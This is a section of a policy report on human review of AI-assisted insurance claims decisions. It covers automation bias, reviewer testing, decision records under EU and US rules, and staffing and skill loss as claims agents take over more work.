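A reviewer who misses many errors could still improve the result. To test this, researchers have to compare people using AI with people alone and with AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

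For insurance, the average matters less than whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. On decision tasks, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

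An insurer may still have good reason to keep human review of refusals when its software is more accurate than its reviewers, because accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose Insurer A's reviewers catch 120 of the 200 wrong refusals but also overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct ones, which is 196. Total errors rise from 200 to 276, so accuracy falls. But 120 customers get money they were owed, while the insurer makes 196 payments it didn't owe. Using the losses from the earlier cost example, €8,000 for a wrongful refusal and €400 for a spoiled correct outcome, the reviewers prevent €960,000 of harm and cause €78,400.

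The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI in them was much weaker than today's. As models improve, adding a person should lower accuracy on more tasks. In most of the experiments, a person and a machine worked on every case together, so the results provide little evidence about the value of routing only some cases to people.

### Does a bad review do more harm than none?

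Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), thinks that requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off. He examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then give faulty systems legitimacy, because an agency can justify adopting an algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks its output, instead of having to defend the algorithm itself. That employee also takes the blame when something goes wrong.

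Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies to insurers with little change. In the example above, A's software without reviewers would send out 200 wrong refusals, while B's software with its reviewers sends out 1,080. If B's managers or its supervisor accepted the worse software because a person would check every refusal, the review has harmed customers far more than it helped them. Knight cites a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* that makes the related point that a human in the loop often serves as symbolic reassurance.

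One reply is that review is useful in some places. A's reviewers catch 60% of errors and B's catch 10%, and an insurer or its supervisor can find out how many its reviewers catch. On this view, the mistake is requiring review without testing it. Green accepts much of this. He proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they present evidence that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and that the public then has a say in whether to use it.

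The remaining dispute is over what an insurer may do while it has no evidence. Green would have it wait, while most of the insurance rules in this report let it go ahead and answer questions later. For refusals, Green's position seems better, because waiting does little harm when handlers can go on deciding these claims themselves, as they did before. For small payments, waiting would delay money to customers in order to prevent errors that mostly hurt the insurer.

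Relying on insurers to test themselves has a weakness, because B has an incentive not to find out that its reviewers catch only one error in ten. An outside examiner would have to ask for the results and treat a missing test as a bad sign. B needs better software, better review or both, but Green's argument doesn't justify simply removing its reviewers, which would raise B's wrong refusals from 1,080 to 1,200.

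### Remedies

The remedy with the most direct experimental support is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though people liked them less. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI when it was right as well as when it was wrong, though they didn't take longer overall.

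Unlike the participants in these experiments, an insurer's reviewers will know the recommendation as soon as a file arrives if software pays the good claims itself and sends them only proposed refusals. Hiding the recommendation then helps only if the queue also includes claims that the software would have paid. The random selection at the end of the routing rule supplies some of these, and the insurer can add more.

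An insurer can use planted test cases to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, which the override rate doesn't measure. It takes old files whose correct outcome experts have settled, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the ordinary work, with a safeguard so that no letter goes out. If B plants 100 wrong refusals and its reviewers catch ten, their true catch rate is probably between 5% and 18%. Dividing the 1.2% override rate by those figures suggests that between 7% and 24% of B's proposed refusals are wrong, which is imprecise but enough to act on. Planted cases also make errors less rare. Two a day would give a reviewer with 40 real cases almost three errors to find instead of fewer than one.

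The main weakness of planted test cases is that an insurer can only plant errors it has thought of. It might test for misread dates for years and never test for a father's heart attack recorded as the applicant's own. Independent re-examination of confirmed refusals can find errors nobody expected, so an insurer needs both. Reviewers should know that test cases exist, even if they don't know which ones they are, because otherwise the first person to discover one will reasonably feel tricked.

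A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work independently. If each of two reviewers at A independently catches 60% of the errors, together they catch 84%, which leaves 32 wrong refusals instead of 80. But reviewers are seldom independent. Both may read the same faulty summary, and the second may relax because the first has already signed. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid on a simulated flight task. A second review also adds nearly 2,000 hours. It makes most sense for refusals that would cost a customer a great deal, with a second reviewer who sees the original documents but not the first reviewer's decision.

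Minimum review times would rule out decisions in 1.2 seconds, but reviewers can satisfy a 12-minute rule by leaving a file open without reading it. Some refusals also need only two minutes. Limiting how many cases a manager can assign works better, for instance to 40 in an eight-hour day if a proper review takes 12 minutes on average. The insurer can then check whether reviewers opened the photographs and the policy, which is harder to fake than review time.

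Targets may matter most, because they can undo all the other remedies. A reviewer whose bonus depends on staying close to the algorithm has a reason to agree with it even after she has judged the case independently. A minimum number of overrides is no better, since reviewers can meet it by reversing refusals at random. In another simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. An insurer can apply this by judging reviewers on planted cases and re-examined files, where agreeing with a wrong recommendation counts against them as much as overturning a right one.

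Making disagreement more work can also push reviewers to agree with the software, though less visibly than a target does. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A refusal letter drafted in advance favours refusal in the same way, so the insurer could have the software draft a payment letter as well, or draft nothing until the reviewer has decided.

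These measures cost money and may not work. If an insurer tries them and its reviewers still catch only one error in ten, it should stop using that software to propose refusals and have handlers decide those claims from the original file.

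## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed

An expert can re-examine a refusal only if the insurer has kept the evidence behind it. Complaints handlers, ombudsmen and courts need the same evidence, often a year or more later, when the reviewer may have forgotten the case or left the company. A decision record is the stored evidence that lets someone reconstruct one decision without asking the people who made it.

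### Documentation, logs and reasons

Insurers and software vendors use "traceability" to mean three different things. Documentation describes how a system's makers built and tested it. An event log lists what happened in a case, and when. The reasons for a decision explain why a customer got a particular outcome, which even excellent documentation of the system may not show.

In the kitchen claim, the documentation might show that the insurer tested its damp model on 20,000 photographs and the model classified 94% correctly. This is evidence that using the model was reasonable, but it can't show whether the model was right about the family's photographs, or even whether the insurer ran the model on them.

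The event log might show that software recommended a refusal at 10:02, that the reviewer opened the file at 10:31 and that she saved a payment of €4,300 at 10:43. The log is good evidence of the order of events, and it can also reveal a review that took only 1.2 seconds. But it doesn't prove that anyone read the file or explain why the family lost €400 for a cabinet.

The reviewer's written reasons explain the decision, but the text alone can't prove that she held them when she decided, because she could have written them after the family complained. A log entry showing that she saved them before the letter went out would rule that out. It wouldn't show whether she wrote the text herself or accepted a paragraph drafted by software, so the record should also identify the author.

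### A record for the kitchen claim

Suppose again that software recommended refusing the whole €5,200 because of long-term damp, and the reviewer changed this to a payment of €4,300. The table gives an invented record of this decision.

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Claim form, photographs, invoices and the scanned plumber's report, each with its time of arrival | Nobody can check whether the software read the documents correctly |
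| Policy wording | The wording the family bought, with the exclusions for pipe repairs and gradual damp and the €300 excess | An appeals handler may apply a newer, stricter wording |
| Rule and model versions | The exact version of each rule and model, with its settings and the instructions it received | The insurer can't find other claims that the same fault affected |
| Retrieved documents | The two policy passages the software looked up | Nobody can tell whether it missed the right passage or misread it |
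| Recommendation | Refuse €5,200; stated reason: long-term damp | Nobody can see that the reviewer disagreed |
| Routing reason | Proposed refusal, so a person must decide | An auditor can't easily test the routing rule |
| What the reviewer saw | The summary screen; she also opened the photographs, the report and the exclusion | A careful review looks the same as a click |
| Changes | From €0 to €4,300, after deducting €200, €400 and €300 | Nobody can trace the final amount to its parts |
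| Reasons | The joint split on 8 May; only one cabinet had old rot | The family can't answer the argument against it |
| Notice to the customer | A copy of the letter, the date and the complaint rights it gave | The insurer can't show what it told the family |
| Later appeal | New evidence, the date it arrived, the new reviewer and the result | Later evidence looks like evidence the first reviewer ignored |

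The last row matters if the family appeals in September and sends a photograph from April in which the cabinet looks sound. If the insurer adds this photograph to the old folder without recording when it arrived, the first reviewer will seem to have overlooked it. If the insurer replaces the old folder with a tidier one, nobody will be able to tell what she knew. The insurer should therefore add new entries to the record and never overwrite existing ones.

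Losing the original documents does much more damage than losing the routing reason or the policy copy. An auditor can usually work out the routing reason from the recommendation and the rule in force at the time, and the family may have its own copy of the policy. But when the software misread the plumber's handwritten 8 as a 3, the mistake was visible only on the scan. If the insurer had kept "3 May" and deleted the scan, its record would have looked complete and consistent despite the wrong date.

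If the record of what the reviewer saw is lost, an expert could still look at the photographs and decide whether €4,300 was right. But nobody could establish whether the insurer had really validated the decision, which matters for whether it counts as solely automated. The insurer can't recover this information later either, since reviewers seldom remember which pages they opened.

### What the rules require insurers to keep

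Annex I of EIOPA's Opinion lists eleven kinds of record for higher-risk uses of AI. Three cover why the insurer uses AI, how the AI fits into its computer systems and which staff designed it. Another three cover how the insurer collects, prepares and improves the data. The other five are the choice of algorithm, the code, the model's performance, its security and an assessment of its impact. For high-impact uses, the code record also includes the training data and the settings needed to train the same model again.

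All eleven records on EIOPA's list concern the system, so an insurer could keep every one of them and still not know why it deducted €400 from the family's claim. The list isn't binding. EIOPA took it from a 2021 report by its expert group on digital ethics and presents it only as an illustration. The Opinion also cites a binding Solvency II rule that requires "adequate and orderly records" of an insurer's business. A supervisor could reasonably read that as covering individual claims decisions, but the rule doesn't specify which fields to record.

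From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. High-risk systems include those that price life and health insurance, but not those that handle claims. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act prescribes exact fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified each result. That record would be just as useful when an insurer refuses a life insurance application.

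Insurers that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Data protection law can change that period, and financial institutions must store the logs with the records they keep under financial services law. Six months may be enough to spot a software fault but is far too short for most disputes. In England, for example, a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. The duty covers only logs under the insurer's control, and the vendor may hold the logs of a hosted model, so the insurer needs a contractual right to copies.

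Logs alone don't prove competent oversight, which the AI Act also requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, warns against treating an organisation chart as proof. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, what triggers her intervention and where she can escalate a case.

In the United States, California's claims regulations already require insurers to keep files detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the important events and their dates. Regulators are now asking the same of AI. Mondaq reports that a presentation at the NAIC's August 2026 meeting listed five considerations for judging the risk of an AI use, including whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain the system's outputs or actions. PYMNTS reports that regulators are also looking at change histories.

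Decision records would also let examiners who use the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement check what managers tell them. Suppose a manager says a handler checks the evidence before every refusal. An examiner could pick 50 refusals and ask for their records. If 12 contain no sign that anyone opened the evidence, the examiner has good reason to look further, because either the manager is wrong or the insurer can't prove that the manager is right.

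### What the customer can find out

The strongest European right to an explanation comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But according to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information the company gave her suggested that she was creditworthy.

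In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the credit assessment company gave her a different result from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain the difference. An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't understand either. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

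For the 45-year-old life insurance applicant, such an explanation might be that he would have got the standard price if his last blood pressure reading had been ten points lower. To work this out a year later, the insurer needs the reading it used and the version of the model it ran then. If it tests its current model instead, it may give him a clear explanation of a procedure it never applied to him.

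This right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. If an insurer adds a real human review, the customer therefore loses the right to this explanation, unless a score determined the outcome, as in SCHUFA. The judgment doesn't bind British courts.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of a system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the customer can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, but only when the decision significantly affects the customer in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A life insurance applicant could use this right, but the family with the flooded kitchen couldn't.

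It is unclear whether Article 86 already has any practical effect. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so an insurer could argue that no system can trigger Article 86 until that definition applies in December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. A cautious insurer would answer the request, since it should know the main elements of its own decision anyway.

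For most refused claims, ordinary insurance law matters more than either of these rights. EU motor insurance rules give an insurer three months to make an injured person a reasoned offer or, if it disputes the claim, to give a reasoned reply. In the United States, the NAIC's model law on claims practices treats failing to explain a denial promptly and reasonably as an unfair practice. Federal rules for employee health plans require the plan to give the specific reasons for a refusal and the plan provisions behind it. In Europe, the duty to explain a refused home insurance claim depends mainly on national law.

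These duties to give reasons apply whether or not software was involved, and meeting them doesn't necessarily reveal that it was. The family could receive a correct explanation of the €400 deduction without learning that software had first recommended refusing everything. EIOPA expects insurers to explain on request, in plain language, how an AI system influenced a decision with a material impact on the customer. This expectation isn't a new legal right, but it gives the family a basis for asking about the software's role and the supervisor a reason to care how the insurer answers.

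### Difficulties with language models

An auditor can rerun a fixed rule to check an old decision it produced. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so running it again can give a different answer. An operator can turn off this randomness, but small rounding differences between runs can still change the answer.

Suppose the model recommends refusing the kitchen claim in 80% of runs. If the insurer runs it again during the appeal, there is a 20% chance that it recommends payment, even though nothing in the file has changed. A rerun can't prove the old record true or false, so the insurer has to save the original output together with the instructions, settings and documents that produced it. If the model is used as an agent, the insurer also has to save each action and what the other software returned.

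An insurer can still run the model again to learn whether the original recommendation depended partly on chance. If 20 runs produce 16 refusals and four payments, it did, and the insurer can then look for similar claims in which a reviewer simply accepted the first answer.

Vendors also change their models, sometimes without changing the product name, and eventually withdraw old versions. The Annex I advice to keep training data and settings is of little use to an insurer that rents a language model, because it normally has neither. EIOPA says insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. Where a vendor's intellectual property limits disclosure, it suggests contract clauses, outside audits and the insurer's own testing.

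The insurer should ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice before the vendor changes or withdraws it. It can also keep 200 old claims with known outcomes and run them through the new version before switching. If the recommendation changes in three of the 200, the update would probably change it in about 30 to 430 of 10,000 similar claims. The insurer should also run the old version several times, because some of those differences may be random. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, the insurer can't rerun it and has only the saved outputs.

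American regulators have been drafting rules that would require vendors to report material changes. According to Mondaq, the first phase covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and motor cover. Claims departments therefore still have to get notice of changes through their vendor contracts.

Explanations written by language models are harder to deal with. If a reviewer asks a model why it recommended a refusal, the model generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the process behind the recommendation. The model might cite dark wood in the photographs when the recommendation depended on the age of the house. Explanations from other sources can also be inaccurate, as the dispute over "equal weighting" shows, but a language model can produce a convincing inaccurate explanation for every file in seconds.

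An insurer can test such an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the model still recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs after someone removes the photographs of the dark wood, the wood probably wasn't the main reason. The test isn't conclusive, because the model may have had a second sufficient reason. Testing every claim would take too long, so the insurer could test a sample and any disputed cases.

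Insurers can also use tools that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. EIOPA mentions two, LIME and SHAP, and wants insurers to document the tools' assumptions and limits. For systems that process images or text and can't be fully explained, EIOPA lets insurers compensate with other measures, such as human oversight, though oversight works only if reviewers catch errors.

For an adverse decision, the simplest solution is for the reviewer to write the insurer's reason herself instead of using the model's explanation. She should link it to what supports it, such as the photograph of the rotten cabinet and the exclusion for gradual damp. The family can then challenge that reason even if no one understands the model. The record should still contain the model's explanation, labelled as generated text, because the reviewer read it and it may have influenced her.

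### How much to keep, and for how long

The GDPR requires insurers to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose and to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it, even though keeping everything forever would be easiest for an auditor. Full logs can also expose private details. The transcript of the family's first call might mention a child's asthma, and a thief or a curious employee could read it years after the kitchen was repaired.

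Much of this risk comes from careless duplication. A medical report might be copied into the logs of the extraction software, the summary tool, the underwriting model, the reviewer's screen and the letter generator. For 10,000 applications, that makes 50,000 copies. The insurer could instead store each report once, protect it against changes and have every log refer to it by a number. An authorised investigator could still see what each system received, and the insurer would have only one copy of each report to secure and delete.

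The outcome should determine how long the insurer keeps the details. An insurer doesn't know at first which claims will lead to disputes, so it should start by recording all of them fully. Once it has paid a small claim in full and the time for a complaint has passed, it can keep the payment record and delete most of the photographs and intermediate outputs. It should keep the full record of a refusal or reduction until the customer can no longer bring a complaint or a lawsuit. Otherwise, customers could have to challenge a decision after the insurer had deleted the evidence.

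Life insurers need to keep records for longer because a dispute over an answer on the application may arise only when the customer dies. That can justify keeping an accepted applicant's medical evidence for decades. This reason doesn't apply to applicants the insurer refused, because there is no policy on which their families could later claim. Once a refused applicant can no longer challenge the decision, the insurer should delete the medical report and keep only anonymous figures for detecting patterns such as discrimination.

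An insurer might also want to use old decision records to train a new fraud model, but the need to defend past decisions doesn't justify that separate purpose. Records of which pages a reviewer opened can be misused in a similar way. They can show whether reviews are real, but a manager could also use them to discipline someone for working slowly one afternoon. The insurer should tell reviewers what it records and limit who can see the records.

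Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping a poor record, because an insurer can store information without making it public. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. It rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. American examiners rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, and Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to secure that protection when they respond.

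A vendor can reasonably object to sending its source code to every customer whose claim is denied, but not to preserving the evidence for a court. An insurer should settle what evidence it can keep and share before it signs the contract. If the vendor won't let it keep the model's outputs or show them to a supervisor, the insurer shouldn't use that model for adverse decisions.

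## How oversight jobs change as automation grows

Decision records let an insurer compare what software proposed with what people decided, and that comparison is its main evidence for automating more. As automation grows, fewer employees decide claims and more check the software that decides them. To follow this change in one team, suppose a home insurer receives 40,000 claims a year, or 160 each working day.

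### One claims team in three stages

Under assisted handling, software reads the documents and suggests an amount, and a handler decides every claim. If each claim takes 45 minutes, the team needs about 17 full-time handlers. A claims manager sets the guidelines and spending limits, and a quality team re-examines some finished files.

Under exception handling, software alone pays 26,000 straightforward claims in full. Handlers decide the other 14,000 claims, including every refusal and reduction. These 14,000 take an hour each because the software handles the easy ones, so the team needs about eight handlers. The manager now also sets a routing rule that affects more customers than any single handler does.

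With supervised agents, software also takes on most of the exceptions. It requests missing invoices, orders inspections and settles 37,000 claims. Handlers decide the remaining 3,000, which are all proposed refusals or reductions that the law or the insurer reserves for a person. This is work for about two people. A few colleagues monitor the agents, can stop them, and re-examine samples.

| Job | Assisted handling | Exception handling | Supervised agents |
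|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules | Claims manager, within the board's policy | Claims manager, with help from data specialists | A named manager, who sets each agent's permissions and limits |
| Handles cases | Handlers decide all 40,000 | Software pays 26,000; handlers decide 14,000 | Agents settle 37,000; handlers decide 3,000 |
| Audits | Quality team checks finished files | Quality team samples automatic payments and refusals separately | Monitoring team samples constantly; internal audit tests the monitoring |
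| Answers to the supervisor | The board | The board | The board |

Supervised agents are still mostly planned rather than in use. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), written by a claims software vendor, reports on the August 2026 meeting where Edin Imsirovic of AM Best spoke to American regulators. The agents he encounters tend to do lower-stakes work, such as research and answering common questions, but he expects that to change within a year.

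### Who is responsible for what

The board answers to the supervisor at every stage because an insurer remains responsible for its AI systems, including those it buys. EIOPA expects board members to know how their company uses AI and what could go wrong, and to set the policy for it. The compliance and audit functions check that the company follows the law, and the data protection officer does the same for personal data. The actuarial function is responsible for controls on AI within its remit, such as AI used in calculating technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims.

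None of these functions has the explicit task of checking whether software made the right decision on a claim. In the kitchen claim, compliance could confirm that the letter explained how to complain, and the data protection officer could confirm that the insurer stored the photographs lawfully, even if the insurer had deducted the wrong cabinet. EIOPA wants insurers to define roles and escalation procedures in their own policies, so each insurer has to assign this task itself. It may appoint an AI officer or a committee, or pay an outside firm to do some of the oversight as long as the firm is independent, but the board would still be responsible for the result.

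Actuaries see a large role for themselves in oversight. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) argues that they have long experience with models and risk, and that their professional bodies can discipline them for poor work. The note gives the views of a working group, not an agreed position of the association, and a profession's account of its own value deserves some caution. But much of the work with supervised agents is statistical, which suits actuaries better than it suits most claims managers, although actuaries are less qualified to judge physical damage, such as how long a cabinet has been wet.

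Claims automation also affects actuaries' estimates. If software pays claims in two days that handlers used to pay in six weeks, early payments rise even though the total cost stays the same. An actuary who projects the final cost from older payment patterns would set aside too much money.

### How many cases to check

When software settles claims alone, the insurer has to estimate the software's error rate from a random sample. Suppose examiners check 300 automatic payments and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So the insurer can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 1%.

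A sample of n cases with no errors supports an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 12 minutes each, 300 cases take 60 hours and 3,000 take 600 hours, a third of one employee's year. If one of the 300 cases contains an error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the insurer would need about 470 cases in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1%.

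This assumes that the examiners recognise every error. If they miss 30% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the error rate no lower than about 1.4%. The result also applies only to the software version that handled those cases, so the count starts again after a significant update.

Small groups of customers need separate samples because an average can hide the errors that affect them. Suppose 2% of the 37,000 claims come from people writing in a second language, and the agents get one in five of these wrong. That makes 148 wrong outcomes a year. A general sample of 300 contains about six such claims, and even if the agents make no other mistakes, there is a 30% chance that the sample contains no errors. A separate sample of 30 claims from this group would almost certainly reveal the problem.

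Rare but severe errors need a different search. If the agents overlook a danger such as a sagging ceiling in one claim in 5,000, about seven families a year are at risk. A random sample of 300 claims has only a 6% chance of including even one such error, and the insurer would need about 15,000 error-free cases to show that the rate is below one in 5,000. Having people read every claim that mentions an injury, exposed wiring or a damaged ceiling is more practical. The insurer still needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

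### When to widen automation and when to reverse it

Suppose the insurer wants to raise its limit for automatic payments from €1,000 to €2,000. Its samples cover only claims up to €1,000, so they provide little evidence about larger ones. While handlers still decide the larger claims, software can record its answers without showing them to anyone. Experts can then examine the claims on which the software and the handler disagreed, and some on which they agreed, since both may be wrong. If the results are good enough, the insurer can raise the limit for some of the larger claims first.

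No law prescribes exact conditions for such a step. The insurer could use the following ones, and should write them down before it has a financial stake in whether they are met.

| Evidence | Widen automation only if | Reverse it if |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | Samples support the chosen limit, overall and for each vulnerable group | Errors exceed the limit, or one severe error could recur |
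| Complaints | Complaints are no more common than when handlers decided these claims | Complaints about one kind of claim suddenly rise |
| Appeal outcomes | Experts have examined the reversals and found no common cause | Several reversals have the same cause |
| Model changes | The new version has passed tests on old cases and a fresh sample | The vendor changes the model without notice |
| Unusual events | The claims resemble those in the tests | A storm, a new fraud or a new policy wording makes them different |

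Three complaints about the same misread invoice are a good reason to pause, but neither a month without complaints nor a low appeal rate proves that the software is safe.

The insurer also has to avoid stopping the agents after every error. Suppose it accepts an error rate of up to 1% and checks 300 cases a month. If the true rate is 0.5%, a rule that stops the agents after any error would do so in about 78% of months. A rule that requires five errors would stop them in about 2% of months at that rate, but in about 95% of months if the true rate rose to 3%. Examiners should still investigate each error, because one that left a family in danger matters more than four that each underpaid someone by €5.

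An insurer can reverse automation in part. According to Coverager, an insurer whose predictive model has drifted might change a threshold, limit where it uses the model or add human review. After a storm, for example, AI agents could keep collecting photographs while people approve the payments. Because AI agents act through other systems, the insurer also has to limit their permissions, log their actions, and be able to stop them and undo what they did.

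Somebody must also have the authority to use those controls. *Are Insurers' Talent Models Ready for AI?* (2026) proposes small teams that watch decisions as they happen. Each team would have a senior manager who can intervene, an insurance expert who recognises odd results, and a technical lead who can trace and fix the cause. Bellizia, Cox and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on reorganising companies, and they report no trial of the idea. Combining these skills seems sensible, but if the senior manager's bonus depends on the number of claims automated, another member of the team should be able to stop the agents without permission.

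### Handling the backlog after a stop

If the insurer stops its software agents, 160 claims a day still arrive. Suppose four employees can decide claims, and each finishes seven a day without them. The backlog grows by 132 claims a day and reaches 1,320 after ten working days. Even with 16 more trained handlers, the team would fall behind by 20 claims a day.

Employees should first check the waiting claims for customers in danger or hardship, and pay for urgent needs such as a hotel room before settling the rest of the claim. They can pay the smallest claims under a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the faulty software. If that removes 60 claims a day, the 20 handlers can decide the other 100 and 40 from the backlog each day, which would clear the backlog in 33 working days. The insurer should tell customers how long they will wait, and shouldn't refuse a claim just because nobody has had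 time to read it.

The agents may also have left claims unfinished, for example by sending a letter without making the payment or making a payment without recording it, so someone has to establish the state of each file before a handler continues. If the fault went unnoticed for ten working days, the agents settled about 1,480 claims in that time, and checking them takes about 300 hours on top of the new work. When the agents restart, people should check their first results before giving them the backlog.

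DORA, the EU law on computer failures in finance, requires insurers to maintain and test business continuity plans. EIOPA also expects fall-back plans for AI systems. These rules mainly cover keeping technology running or restoring it, so an insurer could have a second data centre but nobody left who can decide a claim. Insurers should therefore rehearse a day without the software and count how many claims staff complete correctly.

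### Jobs at Allianz Partners

An insurer that cuts its claims staff loses some of this reserve. The best-documented recent job cuts are at Allianz Partners, the German group's travel insurance and assistance subsidiary. Its chief executive, Tomas Kunzmann, said in July 2026 that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). The company expects to use severance agreements, early retirement and similar arrangements. It cited AI as a reason for the cuts, and Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026) reports that Kunzmann attributed them to the growing use of AI.

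The 1,800 jobs to be cut are in call centres, according to *Allianz Partners, Internal restructuring in World* (2025), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. AI would take over many simple enquiries, such as address changes and questions about the status of a claim, while staff would keep the complex cases. About 14,000 of the company's 22,600 employees work in call centres, so the cuts would remove about 13% of call-centre jobs. Eurofound describes the cuts as worldwide, whereas Kunzmann spoke of Europe. Wood (2026) reports in *Allianz Partners Australia charts growth strategy as Europe cuts 1,800 jobs* that the Australian division has no plans to cut jobs.

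These cuts are planned, and a company may cite AI for savings it wanted anyway. They would also mostly affect people who answer enquiries, so they are weak evidence about the future of people who review refusals. Claims Journal adds that Ergo, Munich Re's primary insurance business, also aims to cut about 1,000 positions in Germany, partly because of AI, but it does not give the number in claims.

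### Do people lose the skills they need?

The closest evidence on what happens when an organisation stops using an automated system comes from accounting. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish IT services company that had used specialised software for over a decade to calculate depreciation on its assets. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

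The accountants couldn't specify everything the new system needed because they didn't know everything the old one had done. They didn't make one necessary adjustment for two years, until they understood why the balance sheet didn't match. One accountant had lost skills, and another had never learned them because the software was already in use when she started. They recovered by studying the regulations, working backwards from the old system's reports, writing manuals, attending courses and buying help from the former vendor.

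Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, so the study can't show how common this is. But it shows how a loss of skill can go unnoticed when software works well, since the accountants had little reason to question results that were nearly always right. Managers may not notice the loss either, according to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). If an insurer asks its handlers whether they could manage without the software, they may therefore confidently say yes and be wrong.

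Medicine has better measurements, but the results conflict. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences in patients or season could explain the drop.

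*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error also allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. Most of the doctors performed only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, which may be too few for skills to fade.

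*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence for skill loss thin and contested, and considers aviation the best-established precedent. Automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People who supervise claims agents would need much the same abilities, but they would have more time to recover them because claims don't have to be decided in seconds.

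Penttinen points out in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, and that the problem arises when people remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. A claims department can manage without fast invoice typists, but it still needs people who can judge from a photograph whether an exclusion for gradual damp applies.

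#### Training without routine cases

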